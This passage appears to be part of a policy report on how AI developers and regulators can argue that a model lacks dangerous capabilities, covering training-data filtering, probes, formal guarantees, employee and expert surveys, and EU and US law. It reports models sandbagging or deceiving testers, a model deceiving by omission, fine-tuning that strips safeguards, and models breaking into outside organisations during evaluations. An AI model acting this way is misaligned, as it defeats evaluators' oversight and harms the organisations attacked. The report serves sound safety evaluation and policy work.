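| Success rate in the simulation | 30% | 7% to 65% | Measured | 0.3% to 3.2% |
| Success on such real networks, relative to the simulation | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Expert guess | 0.6% to 2.4% |
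| Chance that a successful attack causes severe harm | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | Expert guess | 0.4% to 3.7% |

Multiplying the central values gives 50 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.015 severe attacks a year, or a yearly chance of about 1.5%. The last column shows how this chance changes if one input varies and the others stay at their central values. For simplicity, the model assumes that attacks on better-defended targets always fail.

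Only one of the five inputs comes from testing the system. If all five were at the low ends of their ranges, the yearly chance would be 0.007%, and if all were at the high ends, it would be 54%. Even if the developer then ran the simulation thousands of times and found that the success rate was exactly 30%, the extremes would still be 0.03% and 30%. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but more testing of the model can't rule that out.

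The result also includes the risk from attackers who would have succeeded without the model. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer has to guess again, at the attackers' chances of succeeding without it, and subtract that from the result.

The laboratory trial shows how wrong such guesses can be. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. A risk model using those figures would predict 216 extra successes for every 1,000 beginners who used the models. With the internet group's actual rate of 6.6% and the later estimate that models multiply the success rate by 1.32, the number is 21, about a tenth as many. The interval for that number is from 20 fewer successes to 89 more.

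The planners guessed too high, but a developer could just as easily guess too low. A developer who submits a risk model should therefore say where each input came from and test whether the decision changes when several guesses are wrong together. If a regulator accepted a yearly chance of up to 5%, the example would pass with any single input at the unfavourable end of its range, but it would fail, at about 11%, if the number of attacks and the chance of severe harm were both at their high ends.

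## Using training data, model internals and expert judgement as evidence

Four of the five inputs to that risk model were expert guesses. A developer that can't test a capability, or whose tests are no longer informative, may rely entirely on experts to judge whether the AI system has it. The developer may also use the system's internal workings as evidence, or its training data if that data never contained the dangerous knowledge.

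### Knowledge the model was never given

A developer that filters documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data can argue that the model lacks that knowledge. In one respect this is better evidence than a failed test, because a model may withhold knowledge when tested. But the argument holds only if the filter caught the relevant documents, the model can't reconstruct their contents from the remaining data, and nobody supplies the knowledge later.

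O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this argument by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered data. The researchers tried to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge" from the data for the others. This is fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter looked for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training data contained two or more of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all such documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep harmless ones in the data for the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to about 5%. The classifier added less than 1% to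 the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, but first had to repair it, because someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

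O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biothreats. The models still showed substantial resistance. Attackers can typically undo protections added after training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, one of these protections, quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the same text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats.

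The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less than an attacker could do with the several million dollars that OpenAI's researchers assumed for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, which is an obstacle for a lone amateur but not for a government.

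Supplying the information in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Filtering training data supports a claim about what a model knows unaided, which may differ from what it can do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with a search engine could read the same papers without the model. This is a fair point if the attacker understands the papers. But a beginner may not, and the model's ability to read and apply them could then be the main help it gives.

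The argument also works better for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work poorly on propensities, and in other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, since much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which no developer would remove from the training data. The filtering experiments also used small models and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might reconstruct more of what the filter removed.

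A developer who relies on filtering also has to show that the filter worked, which random checks can't do. If an auditor reads 3,000 of the documents that the filter kept and finds nothing dangerous, up to 0.1% of the kept documents could still be dangerous, by the formula used earlier for failed attempts. In a collection of 400 million documents, that is 400,000, many times the number from which O'Brien and colleagues compiled their blocklist. The auditor would learn more by planting known dangerous documents and counting how many get through. If the filter catches all of 3,000 planted documents, it probably misses at most 0.1% of documents like those. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

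### Looking inside the model

Mahran's proof that a capable model can imitate a weaker one applies to an evaluator who sees only behaviour. Inspecting a model's internals could therefore reveal a capability that no behavioural test would. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes while processing a question. If the probe can identify the right answer to virology questions that the model keeps getting wrong, the evaluator has good reason to suspect that the model is more capable than its answers suggest.

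If the probe finds nothing, the evaluator has learned much less, because the model may store the information in a form the probe can't read, or use it only on other kinds of input. Circuit breaking, for example, is meant to scramble the model's processing of a topic so thoroughly that no simple probe could read anything about the topic. An evaluator might conclude that such a model lacks the knowledge, yet some unrelated fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

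O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them. The best available evidence that a model's internals lack a capability is therefore indirect, and comes from altering the model in many ways to see whether the capability returns. Several researchers have argued that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the machinery for the task. But as with any failed search, failing to recover a capability doesn't prove that it is absent, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks set only a lower bound on the worst their models could do.

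Researchers also can't yet reliably tell from a model's internals whether it never learned something or is only suppressing it. O'Brien and colleagues found little work on how the two differ internally, and published their models partly so that others could compare them. Until researchers can make that distinction, inspecting internals can support a claim that a capability is present, but can't establish by itself that one is absent. Anthropic used inspection to look for something present when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, monitoring the model's internal features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived by omission.

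### Proof and the world model

A mathematical proof would avoid the weakness of a failed search, because it covers every case at once. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system can affect its surroundings
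- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate those effects where it can. It can leave out other details.

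For example, an agent might work inside a test network. The world model lists the machines, the connections and what the agent may do on each. The specification is that no message leaves the network. If the verifier proves that no sequence of permitted actions can send a message out, the result holds for every prompt and any number of attempts.

Such a proof would show that the agent's hacking can't do any harm outside this network, however skilled the agent is. A developer could use it in a safety case in place of a claim about capability, but it would no longer apply if someone stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere.

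The main objection is that nobody can verify the world model by proof. A proof shows what follows from a description, but only observation can show whether the description is right. For example, AISI's Zero Energy network had a configuration error, so a valid proof based on the intended design could still have reached a false conclusion.

If the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most *ε*, and there is a chance *δ* that the world model leaves out something important, the total chance of a violation can be as high as about *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, that upper limit is about 1%, and better proofs would hardly lower it.

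Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of world models instead of one. If the proof holds for all of them, only one has to be right. This helps with known uncertainties, such as whether a particular connection is open, but not with a connection that nobody thought of. Formal guarantees therefore look most useful for closed digital systems that people have designed and can inspect. A claim that a chatbot can't help someone make a weapon would need a world model of people, laboratories and pathogens, and nobody is close to having one.

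### Asking the staff

Anthropic has used its employees' judgement to decide whether models have crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which its policy at the time called AI R&D-4. A model reaches this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

In November 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic then asked them how much the model increased their productivity and whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic would count the threshold as not crossed if the median estimated productivity boost was below 3× and fewer than half said yes to the second question.

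None of the 18 thought that the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement (2×), and the mean was 220% (3.2×), which would have been over the limit. Using the median is reasonable because a few enthusiasts can raise the mean. The other condition is harder to defend, because eight of the 18 could have answered "yes" without changing the outcome.

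By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, this time including people who weren't heavy users. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher if given better scaffolding and tools.

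| Answer | At first | After Anthropic contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16, as Anthropic reported it |
| Likely with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic says several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. When Anthropic contacted them, it found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

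METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with using this survey as evidence. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic contacted them, so only 15 people had said that the chance was below 50%. The lowest answer on offer was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. In the earlier cost calculation, a chance of 8.3% was enough to justify safeguards without waiting for a test, and the survey couldn't separate estimates above that level from estimates below it.

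METR also objected to how Anthropic presented the survey. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening lines that the survey would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, but these follow-ups could correct only answers that overstated the risk. If each of the 11 people who said "unlikely" also had a 10% chance of having misread the question, there was a 69% chance that at least one of them would have changed to a more worrying answer if asked.

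The employees who answered the survey, the internal team that reviewed the assessment and the executives who made the decision all worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model on the basis of an employee survey when it could no longer use its usual tests. Mowshowitz thought the release was correct, but that the process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for a later model.

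METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. METR added that even a correct answer to the survey question would not be enough, since AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research.

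Anthropic also had evidence from real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence is useful because a reviewer can examine each failure and try to elicit a success, which isn't possible with an opinion.

### Asking biologists

For biological weapons, Anthropic relied more on outside specialists. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, questioned Opus 4.6 about every stage from an idea to the spread of a pathogen, to judge whether it would meaningfully help someone trying to cause large-scale harm. They generally agreed that it sped up research and produced many ideas, but found that it invented citations, was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones and didn't consistently offer new insights. Anthropic combined their findings with a quantitative risk model and concluded that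 Opus 4.6 was below the company's threshold for the more serious level of biological risk.

These experts know the subject and have less reason than employees to want a release, but they may not know the attackers. Anthropic says that restrictions on information limit its own understanding of who the attackers are and which capabilities they need. An expert can correctly judge that a protocol contains a fatal mistake without knowing whether a particular group would notice and fix it.

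Experts also help set the threshold for concern. In a related trial, scientists with PhDs used the model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously regarded fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to do better to trigger the warning. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, too many to trigger the warning under either threshold, but an average of three would have triggered it under the old one.

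The judgements have since become harder. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The difference between significant help for such attackers and help with a novel weapon is narrow, and well-informed experts could easily disagree about it.

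### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not brought about a sustained doubling of research speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial for METR to test whether people who use AI every day are good judges of how much faster it makes them.

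The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' estimates were even less accurate, although they knew how the study worked.

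| Source | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | – |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | – |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

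The last two rows come from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which METR (2026) published in February. The estimates suggest that newer tools save time, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. The true time savings are therefore probably larger than the estimates.

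The first trial shows that experts and users can share a confident and mistaken belief, but not that they will be wrong in the same way about newer models. The developers in the trial thought that AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, a median estimate of 2× is too high, and the model is further below the threshold than they think. METR's result is therefore a good reason to distrust the precision of staff estimates, but a weaker reason to think that the estimates are dangerously low. The staff's answers about what Opus 4.6 could do with better tools are a greater worry, because the staff had no experience with such tools.

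Such beliefs are also becoming harder to check, because experiments need people who will work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tries a cheaper method. A language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. The method replaces the user's judgement with a model's, which also needs checking.

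### When a judgement adds information

An expert who says that a capability is absent provides evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to say so had it been present. Suppose that a developer starts with a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous capability. A typical expert says "absent" 95% of the time when it is absent, and 40% of the time when it is present. One such verdict lowers the chance from 10% to 4.5%. The value of further verdicts depends on where they come from:

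| Five experts all say "absent" | Chance that the capability is present |
|---|---|
| They judge independently and have no stake | 0.15% |
| They judge independently, but a stake raises their rate of wrongly saying "absent" to 80% | 4.5% |
| Four of them repeat the view of the fifth | 4.5% |

Under these assumptions, five independent experts with no stake would bring the chance below 0.26%, the point at which skipping the better test became the better choice in the earlier calculation. Five experts with a stake would provide about as much evidence as one without. METR recommends larger surveys, but asking more employees helps little if they have all read the same internal discussions and want the same release. Developers should collect each answer before the experts confer, and keep the original answers if experts later change them. An employee who says, against the company's interest, that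 a model has crossed a threshold deserves extra attention.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of experts. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about the effect of AI on their work. The median answer was 3× when METR asked how much faster they worked with AI, but between 1.4× and 2×, depending on the wording, when it asked how much more value they produced. Answers differed noticeably even between two questions about value that METR had intended to be equivalent. METR recruited the workers largely through GitHub, academic directories and its own networks, and few of those it emailed responded, so the figures may not represent technical workers in general. Even so, a developer could report a gain of 1.4× or 3× from the same group, depending on what it asked.

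A good question for experts names the task, the tools and the date, and lets them give any probability, including very small ones. "Will this model complete at least eight of these ten week-long projects without help by 1 June?" is a better question than whether it could replace a junior researcher, because someone can later check the answer. Asking such questions about several models would give each expert a record of accuracy, which verbal ratings don't provide. For example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody can score the earlier rating as right or wrong, because it had no number.

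Experts without a stake in a model's release often lack experience with the model, and Anthropic noted that it is hard to have an informed opinion without using a model extensively. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than the people doing the work. If they work for the same company, though, they have the same stake. A developer could instead give outside specialists several weeks with the unreleased model, the best available tools and the records of its failures, then publish their probability estimates, whatever they are.

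## What AI laws and company frameworks accept

Even a well-supported argument can replace a test only if the rules allow it. The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can't avoid this duty by arguing that a particular model lacks a particular ability, but it can argue that the model isn't in the class the duty covers. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how they assess risk, so a company's own framework largely determines when it needs a test.

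### Arguing out of the EU's testing duty

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also add a model to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

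The presumption is an argument about capability, because it infers what a model can do from the computing power used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same kind of inference to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, combining a lower figure of 10²³ FLOP with the ability to generate language, images or video. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability but prefers it for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

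Under the European Commission's guidelines, evidence about what a model can do overrides the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it can do little else. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose because it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

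A developer can also contest the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the developer bears the burden of rebuttal and may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

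A developer can't fully test an unfinished model, so an early rebuttal has to rely partly on prediction. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives benchmark results and scaling laws as examples of evidence a developer can use. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to quantities such as its training compute, so the developer's case can include a forecast.

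How much a forecast should count depends on its error. Suppose that the most advanced models score 80% on a relevant benchmark and a developer forecasts 60% for its own. Pimpale and colleagues found a typical error of 9.5 points for one forecasting method. If errors are that large and normally distributed, the model has about a 1.8% chance of reaching 80%. If the forecast is 70%, the chance is about 15%. A 1.8% chance might support a rebuttal if several benchmarks agree and they cover the dangerous abilities, but a 15% chance probably shouldn't.

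The timetable also favours argument over testing. A developer that waits until it has to notify the Commission has two weeks to prepare its case, while under the EU's code of practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can start earlier because it plans its compute in advance, but if it doesn't, the Commission will be judging light tests and forecasts.

The definition of high-impact capabilities creates another difficulty because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A model could be as capable and as dangerous as last year's best, yet fall short of this year's. Article 52 requires the developer to show that its model presents no systemic risk, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could therefore argue that a model behind the frontier by definition can't present systemic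 risk. The Commission would do better to assess such a model based on its capabilities rather than its distance from the frontier.

If the Commission accepts a rebuttal that turns out to be wrong, it can still designate the model later. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but not the arguments it has accepted or refused. Without published decisions, a developer can't easily tell how much evidence is enough.

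### The duty to evaluate

For models classed as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and this second duty allows other kinds of evidence. An argument can therefore supplement the required evaluation but can't replace it.

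The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how thorough they must be. Most leading developers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for those details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta hasn't, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, even for a company that has signed it.

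### Where the EU code leaves room for argument

The code's first recital comes closest to a general exemption. It expects developers to need the best current methods, or better ones, in many cases, but accepts a simpler method if that is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". A developer might rely on this for a model that fails even very easy versions of a dangerous task, but not for one forecast to score 10 points below a threshold, because an ordinary forecasting error would close that gap.

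The recital permits a simpler method, which isn't the same as permitting no test. It is also only a guide to interpreting the commitments that follow, and the commitment on evaluations requires state-of-the-art tests without repeating the exception. A developer that skipped a test based on the recital alone would take a legal risk as well as a technical one.

Other recitals also support the use of argument. Assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and developers need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. The code also invokes the precautionary principle, under which developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. A trend can therefore be a reason to list a risk that no test has found yet, but the recital doesn't provide for using a trend to remove one from the list.

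During development, the developer can run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, that don't have to meet the code's full standards. It chooses the points that trigger them, much like those in METR's example policy, and must justify its choice in its framework. If the lighter evaluations or other evidence raise concerns, it must look more closely or carry out a full assessment. Even if they don't, it must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. Between these evaluations, the developer relies on an argument that nothing important has changed since the last assessment.

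In a full assessment, the code separates kinds of evidence that developers might otherwise substitute for one another:

- *Model-independent information* includes research literature, past incidents, the capabilities of other models, reviews of training data, forecasts of general trends, and interviews with experts.
- *Model evaluations* test the model itself, with methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people. They must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.
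- *Risk modelling* sets out the steps by which the model could lead to harm.

The developer combines all of these to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Most of the substitutes for testing discussed so far, including trends and expert judgement, belong to the first group. The code requires developers to gather such evidence and use it to design the evaluations, but they still have to run them. For example, a panel of virologists can help a developer choose what to test, and its verdict can count in the final estimate, but it can't replace the test.

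The code accepts a final estimate given as a rating, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of a probability, so the estimate can be less precise than the evidence behind it. Such a rating is hard to prove wrong later, and a regulator can't tell from it whether the developer thinks the chance of harm is 1% or 10%.

The developer then compares its estimate with risk tiers it has defined itself. For the risks named in the code, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the tiers must be measurable and based at least on capabilities, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. Every assessment therefore includes a claim that some level of capability is absent. The developer must add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Judging by AISI's cyber forecasts,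 which two models substantially exceeded within months, the allowance for historical accuracy would need to be large.

Under the code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if at least one model with publicly available weights is more capable. The reasoning is presumably that a thief could download the better model instead. That reasoning holds if the public model is better at everything that matters, but a model with lower general scores could still be better at, say, designing proteins.

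### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 requires tests to be internally valid (accurate for the test setting), externally valid (accurate outside it) and reproducible by other people. To show external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world. The code therefore requires developers to provide part of the argument that connects a test to its conclusion.

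The rules on elicitation resemble the idea of a bounding adversary, because developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios the developers have identified. They must also test the model with tools and software similar to those it will have when deployed, and minimise the risk that it deceives its testers or deliberately underperforms. A low score from a quick test with a basic prompt doesn't meet this standard, so it can't support a full assessment.

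Evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power and staff, and time to design the tests and fix faults in them. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and Apollo Research had three. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example. But OpenAI has signed the code, and a regulator could reasonably ask why so little time was enough.

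The developer must also bring in independent external evaluators, who must not depend on it financially or be under its control, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption. The only other exception is for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much to allow, so a developer could replace an outside test with a small adjustment to its own estimate.

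The developer must put all of this in a Model Report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This partly meets Barnett and Thiergart's call for developers to declare and justify their assumptions, though the code doesn't require developers to publish the full report.

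The report must contain all relevant test results, how the developer elicited them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to find most faults. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the attempts, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples would be a spoiled attempt. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and the code entitles it to ask for more.

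The developer is the first to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it can't proceed until it has reduced the risk, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If it wrongly decides the risk is acceptable, the Commission has to discover the error.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that deficient safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever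 is higher.

The European Commission's power to run evaluations matters most when a developer has argued for a claim about its model without testing it, because the Commission can then test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, its source code and the systems that run it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, which would prevent the developer from learning the test and preparing its next model for it. It can also appoint independent experts, after checking for any contracts they have had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months.

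If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds on first examination that a developer has broken the Act, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer that relied on a weak argument could therefore miss its planned release date long before it faces any fine.

The Commission may not have enough people to do this often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size can't repeat a full assessment of every new model, so the Commission will have to accept most developers' claims on written evidence and test only a few.

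The AI Office has begun by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Another covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

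According to Mondaq, a developer can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can then evaluate the model if the answers aren't good enough. A developer that defends a capability claim in its reply therefore has a reason to include the evidence against that claim.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received the requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents, in which the two companies' models broke into outside organisations during evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient.

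Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under the code, by contrast, developers should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the Commission will have little power over the claims developers make about unreleased models, even though a capable model can already do harm at that stage.

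In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The only enforcement steps reported for these models by early December were requests for information, so it remains unclear how strong an argument the Commission will demand when it has to decide a case.

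### Disclosure laws in the United States

The main duties in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

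SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test or require outside evaluators. A developer writes its own framework, but it must follow what it publishes and report honestly. If the framework allows it to rely on a similar model or on expert judgement, it can do so. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The developer decides whether an argument is good enough, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the state's law. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A careful argument that turns out to be wrong doesn't break this rule, but making the same claim while hiding a contrary test result probably does.

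New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Neither law gives the state a power like the Commission's to demand a model's weights and run its own evaluation, so officials depend largely on what developers disclose.

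The UK's AISI tests leading models by agreement with their developers and can publish its findings, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a test or reject a developer's argument.

### What company frameworks accept

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks now matters legally as well as internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all evaluate their frontier models and decide for themselves what the results mean, but they differ in what the evidence has to establish.

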